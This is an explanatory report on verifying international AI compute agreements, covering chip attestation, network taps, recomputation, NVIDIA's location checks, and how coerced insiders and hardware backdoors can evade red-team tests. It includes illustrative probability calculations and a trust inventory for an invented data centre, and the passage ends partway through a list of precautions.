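# Coerced insiders and backdoored hardware: assessing the threats to AI compute verification that red-teaming can miss

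## How AI compute verification works

AI compute verification means checking claims about what someone trained or ran on AI chips and where the chips were. AI chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that developers use to train and run large AI models. The most capable models take thousands of these chips working together for months, so anyone who wants to know whether a rival is following a rule about such models can start by accounting for the rival's chips.

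Much of the interest in verification comes from possible agreements between states. Suppose two governments agree that nobody will put a very capable model into wide use until it has been tested for, say, how much it helps people trying to build biological weapons. If one government keeps the rule and the other breaks it, the first has slowed its own industry and still faces the danger from the other's model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed, argues that states may refuse to limit themselves at all unless they can check on each other. It also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons while remaining enemies. Companies face a smaller version of the same problem, since a firm that spends months on safety testing falls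 behind a competitor that skips it.

Chips are more practical for a verifier to track than electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that a cheat could easily hide them.

### Prover and verifier

The *prover* makes claims about its chip use and tries to show that they are true. The *verifier* checks them. A prover may be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. A verifier may be a government body or a third party. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects as a third party.

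The prover begins by declaring which large clusters of chips it owns and what it ran on them. Baker and colleagues then divide the verifier's work into four checks:

- The declared work took place as declared.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- The prover has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

If all four hold, the prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, except through small violations that add up across the checks. A prover that means to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole scheme's chance of detecting it is about equal to the lowest of the four. As a hypothetical example, if three of the checks would each expose a cheat 90 per cent of the time and the fourth only 30 per cent, the scheme's detection rate is about 30 per cent, and improving the other three checks would not raise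 it.

"Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Smaller violations can fall within the margin of error of some methods, and looking for them would require intruding on far more computers.

Secrecy makes verification harder. A full declaration would include the training code, the data and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone could copy to obtain the model). No company or state will hand these to a rival. The usual proposal is to let machines that both sides trust examine the material and release only a short answer, such as pass or fail. The verifier never sees most of the evidence, so it can trust the answer only as much as it trusts those machines and the people who look after them.

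### The six layers

Baker and colleagues sort more than twenty verification methods into six layers, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks alone. They describe the layers as largely independent, but in a real scheme this holds only if the layers share no people or suppliers.

The first layer is inside the prover's own chips. It depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with system software authorised by an approved party, normally the manufacturer. This software constrains everything the chip does afterwards, so it could, for example, make the chip log its work for later examination. The verifier checks which software is running through *attestation*, a device's signed statement about its identity and software. The chip measures its software, typically as short digital fingerprints, and signs the measurements with a private key that its owner should be unable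 to read or replace. The verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects.

A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data to a program that both have read in advance. The hardware runs that program and signs the output. A verifier could use this to test a prover's model without seeing the weights or letting the prover see the test questions and prepare for them.

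On-chip checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any layer, but they require the verifier to trust chips that the other side owns and may have made. By mid-2025, NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and Graphcore had all built or announced some version of Confidential Computing. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the existing versions, and a serious agreement might require replacing the chips.

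The second layer monitors the cables between chips rather than the chips themselves. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange intermediate results. A *network tap* copies or fingerprints this traffic so that analysts can check it against the job the prover declared. Much of the appeal is that engineers could fit some versions to chips already in use. Both sides would have to vet the design, because a tap could leak the prover's secrets or omit traffic the verifier needs to see. The analysis also needs a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides can physically secure. As of 2025, it was still an open research problem how to show from captured traffic that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else.

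Analog sensors make up the third layer, together with *recomputation*. The sensors record physical quantities such as the power a server draws. From a power reading the verifier cannot tell which model a cluster was training, but it can estimate how much computing went on. Recomputation means re-running a sample of the declared work on trusted chips to see whether the results match. The two combine into a kind of bookkeeping. Say that the power meters show a cluster working at full load for 30 days, and recomputation confirms that the declared training run is genuine but would need only 20 days on that cluster. Ten days of work are missing from the declaration. (These figures are invented too.)

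In practice, the accounts of compute use will never match exactly. The same job can give slightly different numbers from one run to the next, so the verifier has to decide how close a match must be. Estimating how efficiently a cluster should have run a particular job is also difficult. A dishonest prover might design code or data to pass a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for this among the problems still to solve. Their scheme places recomputation in this third layer, but a verifier can equally well compare re-run work with what the network taps recorded.

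The last three layers rely on people. Developing a leading model takes a large workforce, and some of those people may disclose a violation. A whistleblower programme gives staff a protected, narrow channel for reporting violations. Inspectors can also interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. National intelligence agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications, which don't require the other side's consent. States have long experience with all three layers, and none requires new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work for verifying AI compute. Much depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

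### How far the technology had come by late 2026

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until research made substantial progress. Only the personnel layers were available at short notice. Some working parts existed, however. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had used Confidential Computing to pilot confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

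In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering company Amodo describes two further pilots from 2026. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on a single rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded red team can attack it. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Demand for this work had also grown by then. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

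Both firms build the systems they describe, so they have an interest in describing them favorably. Even if their account is accurate, it covers only a few racks, usually with tens of chips each, while an international agreement would have to cover many thousands of chips. A working demonstration at this scale is still useful, mainly because it exposes engineering problems that a paper design leaves out, but it gives little idea of how well a full site would withstand a state adversary.

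### NVIDIA's location checks

A narrower kind of verification is already in wide use. In 2025, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, introduced Fleet Intelligence, which helps check, among other things, whether a chip is where its owner says it is. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and smugglers have moved them there through other countries. TRT World reported that US prosecutors have charged China-linked rings with trying to bring more than $160 million worth of NVIDIA processors into China.

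The tool begins with attestation. The customer installs a small open-source program, the agent, on each server. The agent collects telemetry (routine readings such as power use, temperature and faults) and obtains the chip's measurements of its own configuration. According to NVIDIA's technical description, certificates on the device sign these measurements and the agent sends them to an NVIDIA attestation service. The service compares them with reference values from NVIDIA's firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, supports monitoring but not attestation.

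A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its configuration unaltered. It does not show where the chip is. For that, the software would use the delay in communication with servers that NVIDIA runs, according to remarks by an NVIDIA official that TRT World relayed before the tool's release. The reasoning comes from physics. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so if a reply arrives *t* seconds after the query, the distance *d* to the device that sent it satisfies

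*d* ≤ 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

A round trip of one millisecond puts the device within 100 kilometres. Congestion or a roundabout route can lengthen the delay, but nothing can shorten it below the minimum for the distance. A quick reply therefore proves that the device is near, while a slow one proves very little. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but far too coarse to tell one warehouse from the next.

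It is unclear which readings the chip itself signs, which matters because the customer controls the server on which the agent runs. NVIDIA mentions a signature only on the attestation measurements and does not discuss network delay. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of reporting by The Register, says the signature covers the whole package, including the delay. NVIDIA's own description is the better authority, so evaluators should give the location estimate less weight than the attestation until the company clarifies what is signed.

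For its first year the tool was largely voluntary, which limited its value against smuggling because, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, an operator could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for neocloud providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are specialist firms that rent out AI computing power. The tool lets them confirm the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would also keep checking customers' sites in person. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, noted that the announcement came the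 day before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), NVIDIA gave neither a start date nor a precise method for checking location in the audits.

In this scheme the neocloud is the prover and the Bureau is the verifier, but both depend on NVIDIA, which makes the chip, anchors its certificates and runs the service that evaluates it. An American regulator may accept that dependence, but a rival state would not. China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked NVIDIA whether such features could serve as backdoors, which the company denies. The location check also covers only a small part of what an international agreement would need. A Chinese company can rent chips in a third country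 without importing any, and the check does not show what a chip is training, even if the chip has never left its registered address.

### Coercion, backdoors and an invented facility

Every method described so far depends on somebody's honesty and on some device working as its designers intended. An attacker can exploit this by coercing an insider or backdooring the hardware. Red-teaming, in which an authorised team attacks a system within agreed limits to find its weaknesses, can easily miss both kinds of attack.

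*Insider coercion* means using threats, including blackmail, to make a person with trusted access act against the verification scheme. The insider may work for the prover, the verifier or a supplier. Unlike someone who is bribed or acts out of conviction, a coerced insider may have no wish to help the attacker and nothing to gain by it.

A *hardware backdoor*, also called a hardware Trojan, is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip or other device that lets someone bypass or falsify its function. Someone can make the change before or after delivery. The backdoor may do nothing until a rare condition, its *trigger*, activates it, and until then the device can pass ordinary tests.

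A large hypothetical data centre, with round numbers for easy calculation, helps show what an evaluator has to examine. Its owner, the prover, has agreed to declare every big training run to a rival. The data centre's AI servers have 10,000 network taps, which fingerprint the traffic between the chips and send the fingerprints to a single analysis cluster. The cluster compares them with the prover's declarations and re-runs a sample of the declared work. Two people hold the signing keys and use them to approve the software that runs on the taps and the cluster. Twelve inspectors visit the site to examine the equipment. One company makes all the taps.

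## Why a clean red-team report says little about coercion and hardware tampering

Suppose a red team spends three months attacking the invented data centre and finds no way to hide a training run. This may be good evidence that the software is secure, but it is weak evidence that the scheme can withstand coercion and hardware backdoors, because the team was not free to attempt some of these attacks and would probably have missed others that had already taken place.

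### What the rules of engagement exclude

Professional red teams work under *rules of engagement*, which are written limits on what they may attack and how. For example, European banks hire teams to attack their live systems under TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), a framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) maintains. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), contracts with the testers should list forbidden activities, including "blackmail; threatening or bribing employees".

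EU law now makes such tests compulsory for many of the most important financial firms. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows the TIBER-EU model. The regulation's own list of forbidden activities is shorter and does not mention blackmail, threats or bribes, but testers must still respect "ethical and legal boundaries". Their plan must also set ethical limits on social engineering (deceiving staff into giving up access or information). The ECB still uses its TIBER-EU framework for the compulsory tests, and its *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025) explains how large banks should apply it.

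Any lawful test would probably have this limit. A bank that agrees to an attack on its own computers cannot consent on an employee's behalf to a threat against that employee. The threat would also do harm even if the testers revealed an hour later that it was an exercise.

So red teams deceive people instead. That shows whether someone can be fooled, which has little to do with whether the same person would give in to blackmail. One of the two keyholders in the invented data centre might spot every fake email and still knowingly approve a dishonest software update under threat.

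The choice of scenarios narrows the test further. Under the Commission's rules, a specialist firm studies the likely attackers and proposes scenarios. The employee who runs the test for the bank then picks at least three, based partly on which ones the testers think they can carry out. Testers can't carry out real coercion, so it fails that condition however likely attackers are to use it.

A bank generally wants to know its own weaknesses, so the ECB can leave it responsible for the scope of the test. The bank can also keep the test secret from its defenders, so that they behave as usual. But a prover that intends to cheat would want a narrow scope, and a test that two rival governments had to negotiate would be hard to hide from the staff. Lucid Computing's pilot addresses part of this problem by letting the red team control the test plan, but the team still can't attack equipment that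 the owner refuses to let it touch.

### Physical attacks and the threat model

Banking rules allow red teams some physical attacks. The Commission requires outside testers to be skilled in physical penetration, which means getting into buildings and restricted areas. But it forbids them to destroy equipment without authorisation, make uncontrolled changes to it, or attack systems outside the agreed scope.

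These limits are sensible for a test on live systems, but they exclude most of what an evaluator would want to know about a backdoor. Examining a chip's circuits often destroys the chip, and testing at the factory that made it usually requires another company's consent. In the invented data centre, a red team could find out whether a stranger can reach a network tap, but not whether the manufacturer altered the tap before shipping it.

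Chip companies similarly limit their own promises through a *threat model*, a statement of the attacks a product is meant to withstand. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack that let a machine pass the attestation check while its AI workloads ran without the protection it claimed to have. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, and both Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model. Intel had taken the same position on earlier attacks of this type and kept it in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice on the new research.

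For an ordinary cloud customer, the exclusion is defensible. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* summarises the aim of Confidential Computing as protecting data and computation even from an attacker with full control of the machine's software. The customer relies on the cloud company's locks and guards for the rest. In compute verification, however, the suspected cheat may own the building and employ the guards. The vendors' threat model then excludes the attacker the verifier is most worried about, and a red team that followed it could report no findings without making a mistake.

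*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda for AI security, identifies a related gap in FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. The standard covers resistance to tampering, but its designers did not explicitly include state attackers. An evaluator who sees such a certificate therefore needs to check what sort of attacker the test assumed.

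### Tested devices and delivered devices

Even a skilled red team can find only alterations that already exist in the devices it tests, but the verifier depends on whatever is installed for years afterwards. The company that makes the 10,000 taps could give the testers ten clean ones and alter some of the others. Someone else could tamper with a tap on its way to the site, or during a repair a year later. The keyholders could approve new software the week after the test ends.

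The team can improve its chances of finding tampered hardware by choosing devices at random from those already installed, so that the supplier does not know in advance which ones the team will examine. But random selection cannot detect tampering that happens after the examination. Likewise, an inspector whom nobody has threatened in March may be under pressure by September. A clean report therefore becomes less informative as it gets older, even if it was accurate when the team wrote it.

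Attackers usually also have more time. The Commission requires at least 12 weeks of active attack, and the preceding research on likely attackers typically takes about four weeks. A state that prepares for three years has 13 times the 12-week minimum. It can buy or build copies of the verification equipment and practise on them in private, where failed attempts alert nobody. At the real site, it can then use only attacks that have worked repeatedly on the copies.

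This advantage has limits. A replica may differ from the real site in ways the attacker does not know about, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to get past every safeguard on each attempt. Testers can also make up for some of their lack of time, because the Commission's rules allow "leg-ups" (help such as access to an internal network) when testers cannot get through one stage of an attack by themselves. They can then spend the remaining weeks on the later stages.

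### A backdoor that waits for its trigger

Even with the altered device on the test bench, testers will probably see nothing wrong unless they happen to supply the trigger. They send data to the device, compare its output with the correct answer and find no difference.

Some rough arithmetic shows how unlikely they are to find the trigger by chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the trigger is a single 64-bit value and that the testers feed the device random 64-bit values. There are 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The probability that *N* random inputs include the right one is

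1 − (1 − 2⁻⁶⁴)ᴺ ≈ *N* / 2⁶⁴,

where the approximation holds as long as *N* is much smaller than 2⁶⁴. For a trillion inputs (10¹²), this comes to about 5 in 10⁸, or one chance in 18 million.

Faster testing helps little. At an assumed rate of a billion inputs per second, the trillion inputs take about 17 minutes. If the testers ran continuously for 12 weeks, their chance of hitting the trigger would be about 0.04 per cent. A 50 per cent chance would take roughly 400 years.

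Whether random testing finds a hardware backdoor depends heavily on the length of its trigger. A 32-bit trigger has only about 4.3 billion values, so a trillion random inputs would almost certainly hit it. But the attacker chooses the length, and can also choose a condition that does not depend on the input data at all. Testers who do hit the trigger must also notice its effect, which is difficult if the backdoor only slightly changes a fingerprint that nobody is checking at that moment. Examining the circuits avoids the need to guess the trigger, but it has other difficulties.

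### How far a clean report should change an evaluator's mind

Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the scheme has a fatal flaw. Let *d* be the probability that the red team would find the flaw if it were there. For simplicity, assume that the team never reports a fatal flaw that doesn't exist.

A clean report can then arise in two ways. Either the scheme has no fatal flaw, which has probability 1 − *p*, or it has one and the team misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). Together these add up to 1 − *pd*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a fatal flaw remains after a clean report is the second case as a share of both:

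P(flaw | clean report) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If a team tests 1,000 schemes and *p* = 0.3, 300 of them have a fatal flaw. A team with *d* = 0.8 finds 240 of the flaws and misses 60, so it gives clean reports to those 60 schemes and to the 700 sound ones. Of the 760 schemes with clean reports, about 8 per cent are flawed, compared with 30 per cent of all the schemes tested, which is a large improvement.

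If *d* = 0.05, the team finds 15 flaws and misses 285, so 29 per cent of its 985 clean reports go to flawed schemes. If *d* = 0, as when the rules forbid the attack altogether, the figure stays at 30 per cent and the evaluator learns nothing. All these inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real scheme.

Repeating a weak test is a poor substitute for running a better one. If *d* is the chance that a test finds an existing flaw, each independent clean report multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*. It would therefore take 32 reports at *d* = 0.05 to lower the odds as much as one report at *d* = 0.8. But reports from teams that work under the same rules are not independent. If none of the teams may threaten staff, a hundred clean reports are no better evidence about coercion than one.

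A real report is easy to misread because it covers many kinds of flaw at once. The table shows an example with three kinds, again using invented inputs and assuming that the flaws occur independently.

| Kind of fatal flaw | Probability before the test | Chance that the team would find it | Probability after a clean report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software or protocol error | 20% | 80% | 4.8% |
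| Insider whom an attacker can coerce | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Hardware backdoor | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| At least one of these | 35% | – | 22% |

After the test, the overall risk falls from 35 to 22 per cent, but nearly all of the drop is in the software risk. A software error goes from being the most likely way for the scheme to fail to the least likely, so another software test would be a bad use of the evaluator's money.

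Evaluators will rarely have good numbers for *p* or *d*, but they can ask the team how it would have noticed each important attack. The team should be able to point to the tests that would have exposed a mistake in the software that checks signatures. If it can't explain how it would have noticed a blackmailed keyholder, then *d* is close to zero for that attack, and the test should not change the evaluators' view of it.

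### What red-teaming does find

Red-teaming is still useful despite these limits, because one working attack proves that a scheme is vulnerable, even if the team had only a small chance of finding it. A clean report is much weaker evidence than a report of a flaw. Baker and colleagues list red-teaming, by companies and intelligence agencies among others, as part of the work still to do on the technical layers of verification.

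Red-teaming works best on software and protocols, because testers can try thousands of attacks with little effort and the owner can repair the flaws they find. Independent researchers, whose work resembles red-teaming without a client, have repeatedly found flaws in Confidential Computing. One flaw could have let a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) interfere with a virtual machine that the chip was supposed to protect. AMD released fixes, as it reports in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

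Adversarial testing can expose physical flaws in the same way, as TEE.fail shows. The researchers found the weakness because they did not accept the vendors' limits on scope, and their budget of under $1,000 suggests that a modest physical test can be worth paying for. A vendor may also fix a flaw that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD decided to fix it anyway. An evaluator cannot count on this, because a vendor that excludes a type of attack has made no promise about it.

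Widening the scope therefore raises *d*. Suppose that the prover lets the team pick installed taps at random and take them apart, and that this raises the chance of finding a backdoor from 5 to 40 per cent (also an invented figure). With *p* = 0.3 as before, a clean report would leave a risk of about 20 per cent instead of 29. That is still high for an agreement between rivals, but the report would now contain some real information about the hardware. A wider scope helps much less with coercion, since no reasonable scope includes threatening people. The evaluator has to rely on substitutes, such as exercises that start by giving the testers an insider's access.

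Readers can place too much confidence in a red-team report. A bank that completes a TIBER-EU test receives a signed statement, which an outsider could easily mistake for a certificate of security. The supervising authority confirms only that the test followed the required procedure. The outcome "is not a pass or fail", according to *TIBER-EU*, the ECB's public introduction to the framework, because the test is meant to help the bank learn about its strengths and weaknesses. A verification scheme that used the same kind of exercise as a final examination would be relying on it for more than its designers intended.

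### Commercial teams and state attackers

The attacker in a verification scheme may be a state, but most red teams are private companies. Gekker and colleagues argue that red-teaming run by a government and informed by intelligence can assess an AI company more thoroughly than the commercial alternatives. A private team has to use public reports and its own experience to guess at much of what a foreign intelligence service can do. It may imitate last year's known attacks very well without knowing that it has missed a newer one.

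They also suggest that continuous or nearly continuous testing may be more valuable than occasional exercises. Their model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. For compute verification, a permanent team would be particularly useful against tampering during repairs and against software changes after the original test. But it would also create more insiders who know the safeguards in detail, and an attacker could try to coerce any of them.

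The evidence that such assessments work is thin. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether assessors reach consistent results, whether organisations that score well later have fewer security incidents, and whether badly designed assessments create a false sense of security. They want assessors to admit what they cannot yet measure.

The agenda discloses a conflict of interest. Three of its authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments. Experts consulted for the agenda ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness, and Irregular could profit if the field took that advice. RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper with this conflict in mind. The preference for government teams is less suspect than the ranking because it favours a competitor to commercial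 testing, although Irregular could also sell its services to those governments.

Government red teams would create a different problem in an agreement between rivals. A team that finds a way to cheat has a reason to leave it out of the report, because its own government might want to use it. The other side should therefore give little weight to a clean report, however capable the team is. Each government would probably want to send its own testers, and the prover would then have to decide how much of its equipment to open to its rival's testers.

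## Listing the people and parts that could defeat the scheme

Testers from any government need to know which people and parts the verdict depends on. An equipment diagram shows only some of them, because a false verdict of "compliant" can start with a repair technician or a translator as well as with a chip. An evaluator therefore draws up a trust inventory, which lists every person who must act honestly and every part that must work as intended for the verdict to be right.

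### Making the inventory

The first step is to state the exact claim being verified, because its wording determines what counts as a false verdict. For the invented data centre, the claim might be that the site ran no training job above the agreed size between January and June, except those its owner declared. A secret job in July, or at another site, would not make this claim false, so other checks have to cover those cases.

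The evaluator then follows the evidence from the chips, through the taps and the analysis cluster, to the verdict. If the traffic or the re-run work doesn't match the owner's declarations, the cluster's software raises an alarm. An analyst decides whether the alarm is real, and an official combines the results with the inspectors' reports and issues the verdict.

At each step, the evaluator lists every person, device, key and supplier that must be trustworthy. It helps to ask what each device does now and also who designed, made, delivered, installed, updated and repaired it, because asking about its past turns up most of the forgotten entries.

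The supplier of the chips that re-run the declared work could defeat the scheme. The verifier may want to use the same model of chip as the prover, because that makes the results easier to compare. But Baker and colleagues warn that a backdoor in that chip could compromise the re-run as well. They suggest having the prover convert its code to run on hardware that the verifier trusts. Another option is to emulate the suspect chips in software, but one of their interviewees estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, so this would work only for very small jobs.

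For each entry, the evaluator then assumes that every other person is honest and every other part works as intended. If that one person or part could still cause a violation to receive a "compliant" verdict, the evaluator puts the entry at the top of the list.

The order depends on three further questions: how much hidden computing the false verdict would cover (the consequence), how much effort the attacker would need, and how likely someone is to discover the attack. It is safer to sort by consequence first and use effort and likelihood of discovery to separate entries with similar consequences. Scoring the three answers from 1 to 5 and multiplying them can mislead, because a score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much as a score of 2. Multiplying could also put a catastrophic weakness in the middle of the list just because it would be hard to exploit.

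### The inventory for the invented data centre

The table lists entries in rough order of importance and assumes that one keyholder's signature is enough to release new software. "Effort" covers the number of people and the technical work an attacker needs, not how likely a person is to give in to a threat. All ratings are judgements about an imaginary site.

| Person or part | What they could do | Enough alone? | Hidden computing covered | Attacker's effort | Chance of discovery |
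| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyholder who signs software | Approve software that ignores some traffic | Yes | Whole site | Low: one person | Low, unless others check the approved code |
| Analysis cluster and its administrators | Report matches that never occurred | Yes | Whole site | Medium: one guarded location | Low to medium |
| Tap manufacturer | Supply taps that omit some traffic | Yes | Whole site | High: many staff | Depends on how closely others examine the taps |
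| Analyst who reviews alarms | Dismiss a real alarm as a fault | Yes, if nobody reviews dismissals | One job at a time | Low: one person | Medium: the alarm stays on record |
| Installers | Leave cables without taps | Yes, if nobody checks their work | Part of the site | Medium: a whole crew | Medium: inspectors can trace cables |
| Repair staff | Replace good taps with altered ones | Only over several years | Grows with each repair | Medium | Medium |
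| Person who picks the jobs to re-run | Warn the prover which jobs to expect | No | Falsely described jobs | Low: one person | Low |
| Inspectors | Overlook signs of tampering | No | None without other tampering | Medium: they work in teams | Medium: colleagues may notice |
| Whoever runs the whistleblower line | Bury reports or expose the people who make them | No | None without other tampering | Low: one person | Low |
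| Guards | Let an intruder reach the equipment | No | None without other tampering | Low | Medium: cameras may record it |
| Translators | Change what staff tell inspectors | No | None without other tampering | Low: one person | Low, unless a second translator listens |

The keyholder comes first on the assumption that one signature is enough to change the software on both the 10,000 taps and the analysis cluster. If the devices reject software that only one person has signed, neither keyholder can do this alone, and both move down the list. An evaluator should confirm on the devices themselves that two signatures are needed, since a device may accept one even if a written policy requires two.

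A corrupt tap manufacturer could do almost as much damage, but would probably need more accomplices. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, that several layers of staff must approve it, and that the company tests for anomalies. This is one person's account of ordinary practice, and a government that controls the manufacturer could order staff to skip those steps. The "high" effort rating therefore applies only when the attacker doesn't control the company.

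Alarm analysts are easy to overlook because their work resembles routine maintenance. Suppose that one tap in a hundred raises a false alarm each day, so that the analyst dismisses 100 alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. A single dishonest dismissal would look like all the others. A second person reviewing a random 1 per cent of dismissals would probably miss it too, since it would have a 99 per cent chance of being left out of the sample. It would be better to review every alarm that comes from a cluster of neighbouring taps, because a large hidden job would affect many taps at once.

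Repair staff would take longer to install enough altered taps. If a site has 10,000 taps and 2 per cent need replacing each year, the staff replace 200 a year, so they would need five years to install the 1,000 altered taps that a hidden job might require. That is too slow for a cheat in a hurry, but an agreement might last for decades. A sudden rise in repairs would be worth investigating.

The bottom rows still matter. The person who runs the whistleblower line cannot make a tap misreport anything, but if the line is the main way anyone would learn about a corrupt keyholder, its operator can make discovery less likely for the first row and several others. Translators would rank much higher in a scheme that relied mainly on interviews.

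### How strong an attacker to assume

An attack that a company could not carry out may be routine for an intelligence service, so the effort column is of little use until the evaluator has decided who is attacking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes three tiers of attacker. Commercial actors want to avoid costs or reporting rules, and mostly do so by changing software or disguising their work. Well-resourced non-state groups can also physically attack selected devices with equipment that anyone can buy. States have laboratories where they can open a chip and edit its circuits.

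Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to edit thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger from states is a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture, because it spreads through a whole production run. The argument about individual edits is somewhat reassuring for the 10,000 taps once they are in place, but not for the single analysis cluster, where an attacker would have far fewer devices to alter.

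The three tiers also call for different standards of protection. Against companies and non-state groups, Ansari wants cheating to cost more than complying. Against states, he asks only that tampering leave evidence that someone can find later, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. This is realistic, but the evidence helps only if an honest person looks for it and reports it. A scheme that adopts this standard should therefore rank its inspectors higher in the inventory.

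The tiers describe the kind of attack to expect but not how much the attacker can spend. For that, an evaluator can use the five operational-capacity levels from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to protect AI models from theft. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
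| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources but better access | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 | One year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Several years | $1 billion |

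According to RAND, the leading cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. For an agreement between such states, it makes sense to assume an OC5 attacker for every entry that could defeat the scheme on its own, because a state that breaks a major treaty would probably give the operation top priority. OC4 is a reasonable minimum for the rest. A domestic regulator checking a company might start at OC3, which already includes insiders, and go higher if a foreign state could be helping the company.

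These budgets are small compared with what the cheat could gain. RAND cites a reported training cost of nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, a Google model from 2023. A $10 million operation to hide a run of that size would add about 5 per cent to the cost. States may pay even less, because they reuse the tools and networks of agents they build.

RAND also asked experts to rate how feasible each type of attack was at each level. Their ratings correspond to a 20–40 per cent chance of breaking through a device's physical security at OC4 and 40–60 per cent at OC5. For attacks through the services and equipment an organisation buys, the chance of success is above 80 per cent at both levels. These ratings support Ansari's view that states are more dangerous in the supply chain than at the finished device.

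The percentages do not apply to a verification scheme. They describe theft from an average technology company with basic defences, and the supply-chain rating covers software as well as hardware. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later study with 20 experts, assessed the two separately. Software supply-chain attacks scored highly at every level, but the experts thought attackers at OC1 and OC2 would find it much harder to compromise hardware, which takes physical access, contacts in manufacturing or a long-term presence. Experts in the 2024 study also differed widely on supply-chain and physical attacks, and agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels.

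Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign power that has to work in secret. In compute verification, the attacker may instead be the government of the country where the data centre stands, which can openly send its own police into the building. RAND warns that organisations are much harder to protect where the local intelligence services use state power in this way. An evaluator should therefore make an even larger adjustment here and reduce the effort rating for every entry on the list that the prover's government controls, even if the attacker's budget stays the same.

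### Threats from the verifier to the prover

The prover also has reason to be suspicious, because it has to let a rival's equipment into its most valuable data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that taps or sensors could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. A fair assessment therefore makes a second list, of the people and parts that could cause the verification equipment to reveal more than the agreed answer or interfere with the data centre's work.

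Many of the same names appear in a different order. The analysis cluster probably now comes first, because it holds the declared code, data and model weights in one place. The keyholders remain near the top, since a malicious update could make every tap leak data or, if the taps can block traffic, stop the site. Inspectors also rise, because they can learn secrets on a visit without tampering with anything. Even an honestly declared list of data centres could help an enemy choose military targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they shared the locations of their nuclear bases.

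Baker and colleagues propose several precautions:

- Both sides use the same simple, open-source designs, which each has examined.
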